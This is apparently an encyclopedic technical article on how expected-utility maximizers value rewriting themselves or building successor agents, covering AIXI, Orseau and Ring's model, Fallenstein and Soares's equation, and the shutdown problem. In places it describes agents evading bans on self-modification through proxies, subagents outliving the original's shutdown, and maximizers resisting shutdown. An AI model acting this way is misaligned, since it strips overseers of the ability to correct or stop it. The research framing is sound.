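# How an expected-utility maximizer evaluates creating or modifying a successor agent

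## Choosing who acts next: the problem and its basic concepts

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that assigns a number (a utility) to every possible outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted total. Decision theorists usually apply this rule to actions that bring about outcomes directly, such as placing a bet. But an agent that rewrites its own program or builds another machine affects the world mostly by determining what will act afterwards. To value such an action, the agent has to value choices that it will not make itself, or at least not in its present form.

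An agent gets one unit of utility each time it or its successor completes a press of a lever. The agent can keep pressing by hand, which succeeds in half of all time steps on average. Or it can spend the present step installing a program that drives a motor, and then shut down. The motor will complete a press in four steps out of five. Utility in each step counts 0.9 times as much as utility in the step before. Pressing by hand forever is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. Installing the program yields nothing in the present step but is worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7.2 from the next step on. If the program might fail to start, leaving the lever untouched for good, the agent should still install it as long as the chance of success is above 5/7.2, or about 69.4 per cent.

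The arithmetic is this easy only because the program's behaviour is given. If the agent had installed a program that leaves the lever alone, the agent's own movements could have been much the same, but the result would have been worth nothing. An installing action is one that leaves a particular rule for acting in place. It gets most or all of its value from the successor, which is the agent, or later version of the same agent, that acts after the present choice.

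### The agent, the environment and the loop between them

Most of the theory starts from a loop in which the agent sends an action to its environment and the environment sends back an observation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) set out a standard version in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, with finite sets of actions and observations (which they call "percepts"). A history is the sequence of action-observation pairs so far. The agent's belief is a function that takes a history and a next action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history.

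The utility function in this version gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent evaluates a future by summing these numbers over all time steps. A discount factor γ, which was 0.9 in the lever example, shrinks the later terms so that the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each observation includes a reward and the utility is the latest reward.

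With these pieces, the expected utility of taking action *a* after history *h*, and following policy π from then on, is

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,u(hao)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(hao)\,\bigr],\qquad V^{\pi}(h)=Q^{\pi}(h,\pi(h)).$$

Here ρ is the agent's belief, *u* is its utility function, and *hao* is the history extended by action *a* and observation *o*. For each possible next observation, the agent adds the immediate utility to the discounted value of continuing from there, and weights the sum by the observation's probability. The value of continuing has the same form one step later, so the policy π enters the calculation at every future step. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how well the agent predicts which policy will be running.

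Some papers use a shorter version. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), the agent makes a single observation and chooses a single action, so a policy is a function from observations to actions. With three possible observations and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies. Such a policy can still depend on the past if the agent's memory counts as part of what it observes, as it does in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025).

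### What AIXI assumes about its later selves

The best-known ideal agent built on this loop is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and discards programs that conflict with its observations. Then it takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards up to some final time step. No computer could run this procedure. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat AIXI as a good theoretical model of an agent that acts on its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game through a screen and a controller.

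AIXI's formula alternates between two operations. Over the observations that may come next it takes a weighted sum, because AIXI does not control them. Over the actions at every later step it takes a maximum. In the notation above, the term for carrying on becomes

$$V(hao)=\max_{a'}Q(hao,a').$$

Using that maximum means predicting that the agent will pick the best available action at the next step, whatever happens. Fallenstein and Soares describe AIXI as an agent that "takes as given" that its future versions will maximize expected utility.

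AIXI's prediction of its own later actions is sound within the agent-environment loop, because its actions affect only the environment and so cannot change the rule by which it chooses. The later AIXI will run the same calculation on a longer history, and the present one can run it in advance.

This justification no longer holds once an action can change the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that deliberately plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that accidentally drives into a rock and damages its computer. Both actions change the policy that will choose the next action. To represent this, they split each action into two parts, an ordinary action in the world and the name of the policy that will run at the next step. (They use names because policies are functions that return actions, so if actions contained policies themselves, the set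 of policies would have to be larger than itself. As a result, some policies have no name, and no action can install them.) An agent leaves itself unchanged by naming the policy it already uses.

If the agent in the lever example presses with its arm and, in the same step, overwrites its control code with a loop that does nothing, its true expected utility is 0.5, the value of one last press. But an agent that still assumes its later self will choose well calculates 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, where the second term is the value of all the good presses to come. It calculates the same value for pressing and leaving its code alone, so it doesn't account for the damage.

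Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They call an agent "ignorant" if it judges the future as though its current policy will make all the later choices. For such an agent, two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make at some step have the same value, provided that utilities, beliefs and the available policies do not themselves depend on which modifications took place. The agent is therefore indifferent to damaging itself, and if it breaks the tie the wrong way, its later performance can be arbitrarily bad. More knowledge does not necessarily fix this because, as Everitt and colleagues note, an agent could have a world-model that includes self-modification and still optimize the ignorant value function. The value function's term for future value has to change.

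The obvious repair is to replace the maximum with the action the installed program will actually produce. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes this substitution in a model where the environment can read and write the agent's code. The drawback is that an agent with a modifiable successor can't predict the successor's actions by working out what would be best, as AIXI can for its later self. It has to work out what a particular piece of code will do, which may have little to do with what is best.

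### Rewriting oneself and building another agent

In the lever example, the motor program produces the same number of presses whether it runs in a box bolted to the lever or in the agent's own memory. The standard loop nevertheless treats the two cases differently. A box on the lever is part of the environment. AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable environment, including ones with boxes that run programs, so AIXI could learn that a box does nothing and value it accordingly. If the same idle program were in AIXI's own memory, it would be outside everything AIXI models, and AIXI would still calculate as if the program made excellent choices. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out more generally that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict changes to its own source code.

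Fallenstein and Soares remove the difference between self-modification and building a new agent by treating every later version of the agent as part of the environment. In their model, an action specifies both what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it will be in afterwards. The agent therefore has to justify keeping its old code with the same tools it would use to justify a radical redesign. One reason to model agents this way is that an agent might improve itself by spreading over many computers, until no single machine fills the role of "the agent" in the agent-environment loop. It would be hard to say whether such an agent had modified itself or built others, and the value of what it did should not depend on the answer.

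The same equivalence would let a system get around a ban on self-modification. In a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), Omohundro imagined a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code. If a change would serve its goals, the system could build proxy agents to carry out the modified computations, or run an interpreter on top of its old code and edit the interpreted layer instead. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly group three situations as "robust delegation": an agent that learns over time, an agent that makes a large improvement to itself, and an agent that builds a powerful tool. Demski and colleagues go further and use agent-moments, rather than lasting agents, as their basic concept. An agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision, and they ask whether one agent-moment would want to modify another, given the chance. The two may belong to the same machine, to two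 machines, or to a machine and a person.

The remaining difference is that a builder usually still exists after it has built something. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) discusses subagents, such as copies of an agent's source code on additional machines, and points out that these may keep running after someone has shut down the original. When builder and successor act at the same time, the value of installing the successor depends on how their actions combine. The lever example avoids this complication because the agent shuts down once the motor is running. Most of the formal models avoid it by having exactly one policy in charge at each step.

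### Different policies, different beliefs, different goals

A successor can differ from the agent that installs it in its policy, its beliefs or its goals. Suppose three programs for the lever never press it. The first has a bug that makes it wait when it should press, the second has the right goal but is sure the lever is disconnected, and the third prefers the lever at rest. An agent that values presses and is sure that all three will stay idle should give each an expected utility of zero, because a successor affects the formula only through its policy, which is what it does.

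The three programs can behave differently when circumstances change. If the program with the false belief sees evidence that the lever works, it may start pressing. The same evidence will not change the behavior of a program that wants the lever left alone, and the bug may or may not matter in the new situation. An agent that can list every observation its successor might meet, and the response to each, doesn't need to distinguish the three. More realistically, an agent has no such list and has to infer what its successor will do from the successor's beliefs and desires.

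Everitt and colleagues model changes of policy and changes of utility function separately, then show that the two are closely related. A new utility function changes behaviour by changing which policy is optimal. Conversely, at least where self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, even if only a contrived one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. A successor's goals therefore cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. Giving a successor a new goal also leaves open which utility function should be used to evaluate the result. In the lever example, the installing agent uses its own, so the successor's goals matter to it only through the policy they produce.

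Everitt and colleagues assume in this model that self-modifications do not change the agent's probabilities for future observations. They call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The agent can still learn. A policy assigns an action to each possible history, so an agent that acts differently after new evidence may be following the same policy throughout. Standard learning algorithms do this, and Everitt and colleagues do not count them as self-modifying. The assumption does exclude a successor that draws different conclusions from the same history because something has changed how it reasons.

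Such a successor may well be worth having. Suppose only one of two levers works, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the working one. If it commits to a lever now, it will waste half of its presses in expectation. A successor with a sensor that finds the working lever would waste none, and the agent can tell this without knowing which lever the successor will press. The calculation still uses the installing agent's own probabilities, so if the agent is wrong about the sensor, it will also misjudge the successor.

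### Origins

The idea of a program that weighs up its own replacement goes back at least to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), a report on software that rewrites any part of its code once it has proved the rewrite useful. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring brought self-modification into the AIXI framework with two companion papers in 2011 and the space-time embedded model in 2012. From 2013 much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about agents that create similar or better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes this repeating pattern as an agent "tiling itself". Fallenstein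 and Soares published an equation in 2014 for the expected utility of leaving a given policy in charge, and a report in January 2015 on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues at the Australian National University grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series. Most of MIRI's early results concerned agents that must prove things about their successors. Demski and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with results, which they call sketches, for agents that only maximize expected utility.

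## The expected utility of installing a successor

An agent that installs a successor has to predict which policy will run next, and the standard loop gives it no way to do so. Orseau and Ring developed their 2012 model by moving the policy into the world that the agent models, in three stages. First, they let the policy output both an action and the policy for the next step. Then they limited the agent to proposing the next policy and had the environment return the one that will actually run, which may be the proposal, a damaged copy of it or something else. Finally, they had the environment carry out the agent's computations too, as the physical world does for any real computer.

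After the last stage, actions and observations no longer need separate symbols. The agent receives new information as a change in its own state, and acts by being in one state rather than another. "Policy" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the standard loop, referring to the agent's complete state at one moment, including its memory and code.

### Orseau and Ring's model

Π is the set of all policies, and π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on are the policies that run at successive times. The function ρ(π_{t+1} | π_{1:t}) gives the probability that π_{t+1} runs next if the policies so far were π₁ to π_t. The utility *u*(π_{1:t}) of each such sequence again lies between 0 and 1. The discount factors γ_t add up to 1, so the total can't exceed 1 either. The best first policy is the one with the highest expected total:

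$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^{\ell}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})\;\Big|\;\pi_1=\pi\Bigr].$$

Here Π^ℓ is the set of policies at most ℓ bits long. Orseau and Ring added this limit because the best first policy might otherwise be infinitely long, and they interpret ℓ as the most code the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to π₁, so later policies can be longer if the environment has room for them. The model needs no separate limit on computing time, since ρ already determines how far a program gets in each step.

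The lever example fits this form. Let a step be worth 0.5 when the agent presses by hand, 0.8 when the motor program is running and 0 when neither happens. Let the discount factors be 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, the earlier discounting scaled to add up to 1. Pressing by hand forever is then worth 0.5, and installing a motor program that is certain to start and keep running is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Suppose instead that after each step with the motor running there is a 5 per cent chance that a voltage spike wipes the program for good, while the hand-pressing code is safe in read-only memory. The motor's first step still contributes 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072, but each later step contributes only 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 times as much as the one before. Installing is now worth 0.072/(1 − 0.855), or about 0.497, so the agent should keep pressing by hand.

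The standard agent-environment loop cannot represent a voltage spike in the agent's hardware, but Orseau and Ring's framework can. Their agents can also die, predict that people will give them better sensors or faster code, and plan improvements to their own hardware. Rewards can depend on which program the agent is. For any agent, some environment gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can match all others in every environment, even in the long run.

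Although *u* depends only on the sequence of policies, it can still capture an agent's concern for things outside itself, such as levers, because from the second step onwards π_t can include any part of the environment that matters to the utility, up to the whole of it. Orseau and Ring give an example in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The first policy is a patch of cells, and utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in it, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best first patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and the heart may end up far from the cells where it began. The utility function is used only to choose the patch, so nothing in the patch has to represent it.

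The programmers make that choice, and everything afterwards follows from ρ. Fallenstein and Soares put the agent in the programmers' position. They argue that if the formula describes the problem of building a first agent, it also describes the problem a self-improving agent faces in choosing its next version.

The formula is rather opaque for that purpose. Orseau and Ring concede that it hides the interaction loop, which makes an agent's behavior harder to reason about. They also admit that they know very little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. An agent considering one particular installation needs a calculation with fewer unknowns.

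### The one-step equation

Fallenstein and Soares reintroduced observations and actions and looked only one step ahead. The agent has observed *o* and is considering action *a*. If all goes well, *a* will leave policy π′ in charge, and π′ will receive the next observation *o*′ and take the action π′(*o*′). A prime marks whatever belongs to the next step.

The equation follows from the ordinary rules for expectations, as Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed. A causal graph is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent is one node in it, and the place where a successor might act is another. Let *U* be the utility of the whole outcome. The expected utility of the action is

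$$EU(o,a)=\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid O=o,\ do(A:=a)\,],$$

where *do*(*A* := *a*) means that the agent sets its action to *a*. Let *S* be the event that the successor's node really does act as π′ prescribes. Either *S* happens or it doesn't, so, with *o* and *a* held fixed throughout,

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=P(\text{not }S)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{not }S]+P(S)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid S].$$

The last term covers every observation that the successor might make, and the agent can split it up accordingly:

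$$P(S)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid S]=\sum_{o'}P(S\text{ and }o')\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid S,\,o'].$$

If *S* happens and the observation is *o*′, the successor's action is π′(*o*′). The final factor is therefore the expected utility of taking that action after that observation, or EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)). With P′(∗) for the probability that *S* does not happen, EU′∗ for the expected utility in that case, and P′(*o*′) for the probability that *S* happens and the successor observes *o*′, the result is Fallenstein and Soares's equation:

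$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\cdot EU'_{*}+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'(o')).$$

(The definitions that Soares prints make P′(*o*′) the probability of *o*′ given that the installation succeeds. Those probabilities add up to 1 without the failure branch, so each needs multiplying by the chance of success, as in Soares's own derivation.)

The first term is the failure branch, in which the next step is something other than π′ observing and then acting. The sum uses π′(*o*′), the action the installed program will take, whether good or bad, whereas AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions. There is no separate term for utility in the present step because EU′ and EU′∗ already include it, along with everything that happens after the successor's next action.

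EU′ therefore also has to include the risks of any installations the successor later makes. If each of 100 installations has an independent 1 per cent risk of failure, the chance of no failure is only about 37 per cent. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, requires that the total probability of catastrophe not include a significant independent contribution from each self-modification.

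P′ and EU′ depend on *o* and *a*, although the notation omits this. Two ways of installing the same program can differ in the resources they use, how often they fail and what the successor will observe, so the agent needs new values of both for each action it considers. It also needs grounds for believing that *a* installs π′. Soares first assumes that installation is certain to succeed, which makes the failure term zero, then relaxes this assumption because cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents might interfere. Certainty is possible in some artificial worlds, such as Botworld, a grid of robots and processors that Soares and Fallenstein designed. An agent that knows Botworld's rules well enough can prove that its own robot, or one it is able to build, will run a chosen program in the next step.

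### A worked example

Suppose the lever will turn out to be either loose or stiff at the next step. The agent can install a new program or keep its present policy. It also needs the equation to evaluate keeping the policy, because its code has to survive until the next step.

| Next step | Install: probability × utility | Keep: probability × utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lever loose | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.540 | 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.520 |
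| Lever stiff | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.33 × 0.4 = 0.132 |
| Failure (∗) | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 |
| Expected utility | 0.710 | 0.656 |

The agent should install the program, even though failure is then five times as likely. If the odds of a loose lever to a stiff one stay at 2:1, a successful installation is worth (2 × 0.9 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.767. With a failure probability of *p*, installing is worth 0.767(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*, which equals the present policy's 0.656 when *p* is about 0.195. If *p* is higher, the agent should keep its present policy.

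A bug in the new program can also reverse the decision. If the program's response to a stiff lever has a utility of only 0.1, installing it has an expected utility of 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.59, and the agent should keep its current code.

### Why the agent need not compute EU

In the example, somebody has already worked out all the utilities. Fallenstein and Soares assume that their agent has a definition of EU, written in the language of set theory, but not that it ever evaluates EU for a particular *o* and *a*.

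Evaluating this sum directly would usually be infeasible. If the next observation consists of 1,000 bits, the sum has 2^1000 terms, and for each term the agent would have to work out what π′ does. Even a single run of π′ might take longer than the agent has. A further difficulty, which MIRI points out in its summary of its 2015 report, is that an agent able to predict the actions of smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are.

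The agent needs to compare two expected utilities, and it can often do this without knowing either. Suppose it can't tell how the new program will handle a stiff lever. The other two terms for installing add up to 0.56, so installing is better as long as the unknown response is worth more than 0.32. A proof that the response is worth more than this is enough for the agent to decide, even without the exact figure. In Fallenstein and Soares's set-up, the agent takes a proposed action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a default fallback policy.

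Knowing only that the new program will do at least as well as the present policy in both cases is not enough to justify installing it. The agent can then count on 0.8 with a loose lever and 0.4 with a stiff one, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62. This is less than the 0.656 for doing nothing, because installing the program is riskier. With the odds still at 2:1, the guarantee would be enough only if the failure probability were below about 2.3 per cent.

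Yudkowsky defends definitions that nobody can evaluate by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power isn't enough to build a chess computer, but someone who couldn't describe the unlimited player would be confused about the game. A computable agent can also satisfy an uncomputable definition, as Orseau and Ring note about an intermediate version of their model with fixed limits on time and memory. Still, a definition of EU doesn't give the agent a method for making the comparisons it needs. MIRI's summary criticizes expected-utility maximization for this reason, as a framework that fails to capture abstract reasoning about successors.

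### The naturalistic principle

The one-step equation is the same whether π′ will run in the agent's own memory or on a new machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had argued for this kind of uniformity a year earlier, in the paper that Yudkowsky's post announced. Their naturalistic principle is that an agent should think of itself as part of the world, and so should judge building an agent or changing itself by the same criterion as any other action.

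Designers have a reason to want separate criteria for internal and external actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents act only on proofs, but a consistent proof system can't establish, in general, that whatever it proves is true. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle, and because of it an agent has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same system. A sharp line between internal and external actions would remove the difficulty. The agent could take an external action if it had proved that the action achieves the goal, and make an internal change if it had proved that its later self would act only on proofs that meet this same two-part rule. It would never have to infer that what its later self proves is true.

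It's unclear which half of the rule applies when an agent attaches a new processor to itself, because doing so turns part of the outside world into part of its mind. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had similar trouble defining self-modification. One observed that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another suggested counting only changes to a machine's rules, not to the contents of its memory. Someone pointed out in reply that a universal Turing machine can emulate a machine with changing rules without changing its own.

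Even if the line between internal changes and external actions were clear, a stricter rule for internal changes would be open to workarounds. Omohundro described a system that builds proxies to avoid touching its own code. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version, the agent builds an external device that happens to make the prohibited internal change. The agent need not intend to evade the rule, because a device that makes a valuable change is itself valuable, and an agent that looks for valuable external actions is likely to find it.

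The stricter rule can even leave the agent worse off than no rule. Suppose the rule allows a self-modification only if it raises expected utility by at least 0.1. Installing the new lever program by direct rewriting gains only 0.71 − 0.656 = 0.054, so the agent may not do it. But suppose the agent could also build a machine that copies the program into its memory, with a failure probability of 15 per cent instead of 10. The expected utility of building the machine is 0.85 × 0.767 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 0.682, which is higher than the 0.656 from keeping the present policy. Because building the machine is an external action, the margin doesn't apply, and the agent installs the same successor by a less reliable method. To prevent this, the designer would have to apply the margin to every external action that might lead to a change in the agent. Almost any action might, so the agent would again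 be judging nearly all its actions by a single criterion.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that an AI unable to modify itself might be safe from its own stupidity. If it came to believe that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, it could not do so. This is a physical barrier, not a criterion for choosing actions, and it protects against a bad decision only while the agent also cannot build something that gets past it.

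An agent can judge all installations by one criterion and still assign them different chances of success. Yudkowsky expects self-modification to happen, at least at first, inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. An agent may therefore have good reason to assign a lower failure probability to rewriting its own memory than to assembling a machine in a workshop. This difference belongs in the P′(∗) term of the one-step equation, where the agent can weigh it against whatever the new machine would do better.

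## When there is no successor to act

The failure branch of the one-step equation covers every way the planned successor might not get to act. The agent may never finish building the machine, or a falling rock may crush it. The new program may halt, or loop forever, without returning an action. Something outside may rewrite the code, so that a program other than π′ runs. (Ring and Orseau call this exposure to the environment "mortality".) Fallenstein and Soares represent all these cases with one symbol, P′(∗), the probability that the boundary between agent and environment is about to break down.

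These cases need a separate probability and utility because every other term in the equation requires an observation *o*′ and a response π′(*o*′), and a crushed machine has neither. What happens after a failure can still be better or worse. Suppose six failures in ten leave the lever idle, which is worth 0.1, and in the other four a person comes to press it by hand, which is worth 0.35. The failure utility EU′∗ is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.2, the figure in the earlier table. If the most likely failure were an intruder installing a program that breaks levers, EU′∗ could be lower than the value of an idle lever.

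An agent could drop the branch and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier table, installing the new program is then worth 0.767 and keeping the old one is worth 0.665, so the agent installs, as it should. But if installing fails 30 per cent of the time, well above the break-even point of about 19.5 per cent, the agent should keep the old program. It would still install, because rescaling amounts to assuming that the installation will work, which leaves the value of installing at 0.767 even if 99 installations in 100 fail.

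### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's own beliefs contain a gap of this kind. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing predictions at some point. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. An assignment of probabilities that may fall short in this way is called a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed reading the shortfall

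$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)$$

as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Death here means that no further observation arrives, so the agent has nothing to respond to and stops acting.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state of permanent zero reward. They add a "death" observation to the environment, give it the missing probability and a reward of 0, and have it repeat forever once it occurs. The probabilities then add up to 1, and every policy keeps its value because each new term in the sum is a probability multiplied by zero. An agent that uses a semimeasure therefore acts as though EU′∗ were 0, even if nobody chose that number.

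Whether death's value of zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment and always has some action whose value is not zero. If no reward is negative, this agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best. The same shift would not change the behavior of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1, because it would lower the value of every policy by the same amount.

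These two theorems are about certain death, but the position of zero also matters for small risks. Take the earlier table, with failure probabilities of 10 and 2 per cent, set the utility of failure to 0 and add a constant *c* to every other utility. The expected utilities become

$$\text{install: }0.69+0.9c,\qquad\text{keep: }0.652+0.98c.$$

The agent installs the program if *c* is below 0.475 and keeps its present policy if *c* is above it. A higher *c* favors keeping the policy, because that option is more likely to avoid failure and so receive the constant. If *c* is −1, installing is worth −0.21 and keeping is worth −0.328, but building a machine that is sure not to start is worth 0, which is better than either. If *c* is also added to the utility of failure, both options gain *c*, so it doesn't affect the choice.

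Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately use negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that such an agent, though fairly safe, is not very useful because it shuts itself down when it should be working.

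AIXI does not know its true environment, and it has difficulty learning its own risk of death because it never observes its death. Suppose it considers two hypotheses that differ only in their risk of death, which is 5 per cent at every step in one and zero in the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.95, so even odds become about 13 to 1 in favour of the safe one after 50 steps. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it takes, tends to zero even if the true risk does not, though it can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. An agent that has survived many risky installations would therefore set P′(∗) too low for the next one. Someone who watched a thousand such agents would have seen the failures and could estimate the risk correctly.

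### A utility for the world afterwards

The direct way to fix the arbitrary zero is to give failure a utility that reflects what happens next. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions that cover finite histories, which are interactions that stopped, as well as infinite ones. Adding a constant to the utility of every history then does not change the agent's choices.

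However, a history contains only what the agent has observed. The same finite history can be followed by a person taking over the lever or by the lever rusting, and it has the same utility either way. An agent that cares about the lever has to average over these possibilities, and so must predict events it will never see.

An agent that does this will take greater risks with its successors when failure would leave the world in good shape. In the case where installing fails 30 per cent of the time, the agent keeps its present policy if failure has a utility of 0.2, but installing becomes the better option if that utility is above about 0.41. Putting a second machine on standby to press the lever could raise the utility of failure enough to justify the risk.

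### Ignorance and the worst case

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's missing probability tends to match a chance of death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be a poor hypothesis. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. A semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability differently. To value a policy, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation that still works when probabilities are not additive. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

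If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst that can follow is zero reward forever, so the Choquet value equals the value under the death reading. The two values can differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 earns a reward of 1, and action 2 earns a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has weight 2^(−*t*). Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3 under the death reading.

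Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of action 2 is higher than this, and the difference is enough to reverse the choice. No reward in this environment is below 1, so even in the worst case the agent counts on a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 1. It also gets an extra 1 at each step that the interaction survives, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Always taking action 2 is therefore worth 4/3, so the supposedly pessimistic agent takes the dangerous action.

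In the lever example, again with failure probabilities of 10 and 2 per cent, this treatment removes the dependence on *c*, because adding a constant raises the worst outcome too. The choice depends instead on how bad the worst outcome is. If its utility is *m*, installing is worth 0.69 + 0.1*m* and keeping is worth 0.652 + 0.02*m*, so the agent refuses to install if *m* is below −0.475. A single sufficiently bad outcome could therefore stop it from building a useful successor, however unlikely that outcome was. This caution may be reasonable when the agent has no prediction from its models, but not when it has good statistics on how often processors fail. Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

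The Choquet treatment has a computational advantage over the death reading. Under fairly mild conditions, a program can approximate the Choquet value ever more closely from below. A program generally cannot do the same for the value under the death reading when some rewards are negative.

### Ignoring when the run ends

With either treatment, an agent usually has a reason to make failure more or less likely. This is a problem if the "failure" is a person switching the agent off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The agent predicts its own later choices and cares about the prospects that result, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under some standard conditions on its preferences, the agent reliably prevents the press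 if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed. Adjusting the utility of shutdown can turn the first kind of agent into the second, but only an exact tie between the two prospects would remove both incentives.

In 2025 Thornley proposed making the agent ignore the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Designers would train the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, the agent will then calculate its expected utility given each possible length and add the results without weighting them by the probability of each length.

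Suppose an agent that wants paperclips will make one paperclip if people shut it down early and three if they shut it down late. Early shutdown is 90 per cent likely, but the agent can reduce that to 10 per cent by giving up one paperclip. An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown, because this raises the expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8. Thornley's agent compares the results separately for each shutdown time. Resisting leaves it with none instead of one if shutdown comes early, and two instead of three if it comes late. Because resisting is worse in both cases, the agent allows the shutdown.

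The same indifference makes the agent reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn a dollar legally or steal two. Either way it will earn another 100 dollars if it is still running at the next step, but theft raises the probability of shutdown before then from 1 to 99 per cent. Working has an expected return of 100 dollars and stealing has one of 3 dollars, yet the agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down before the next step. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it, since it won't resist. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

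Suppose installing the new lever program carries a 30 per cent risk that people will shut the system down, leaving a utility of 0.2. Thornley's agent installs it anyway, and would do so even if the risk were 99 per cent. Because shutdown is worth the same whichever option the agent chooses, it makes the same choice as an agent that drops the failure branch and rescales. The indifference applies only to shutdown, so such a robot could still give something up to avoid being hit by a car. An agent that builds successors would therefore have to split P′(∗) into the probability of accidents, which it counts, and the probability of shutdown, which it ignores.

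A successor might also resist shutdown on its builder's behalf. Thornley answers that exact copies would share the builder's indifference, and that producing capable successors without that indifference would probably take a training process, which people could watch for. This answer is more reassuring for agents that copy themselves than for agents that can write a new program from scratch. The proposal also needs a rule about whose shutdown ends a trajectory. If only the builder's shutdown ends it, a successor's later work can add to the utility of trajectories of every length, and the builder has a reason to protect the successor from shutdown.

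### Several successors at once

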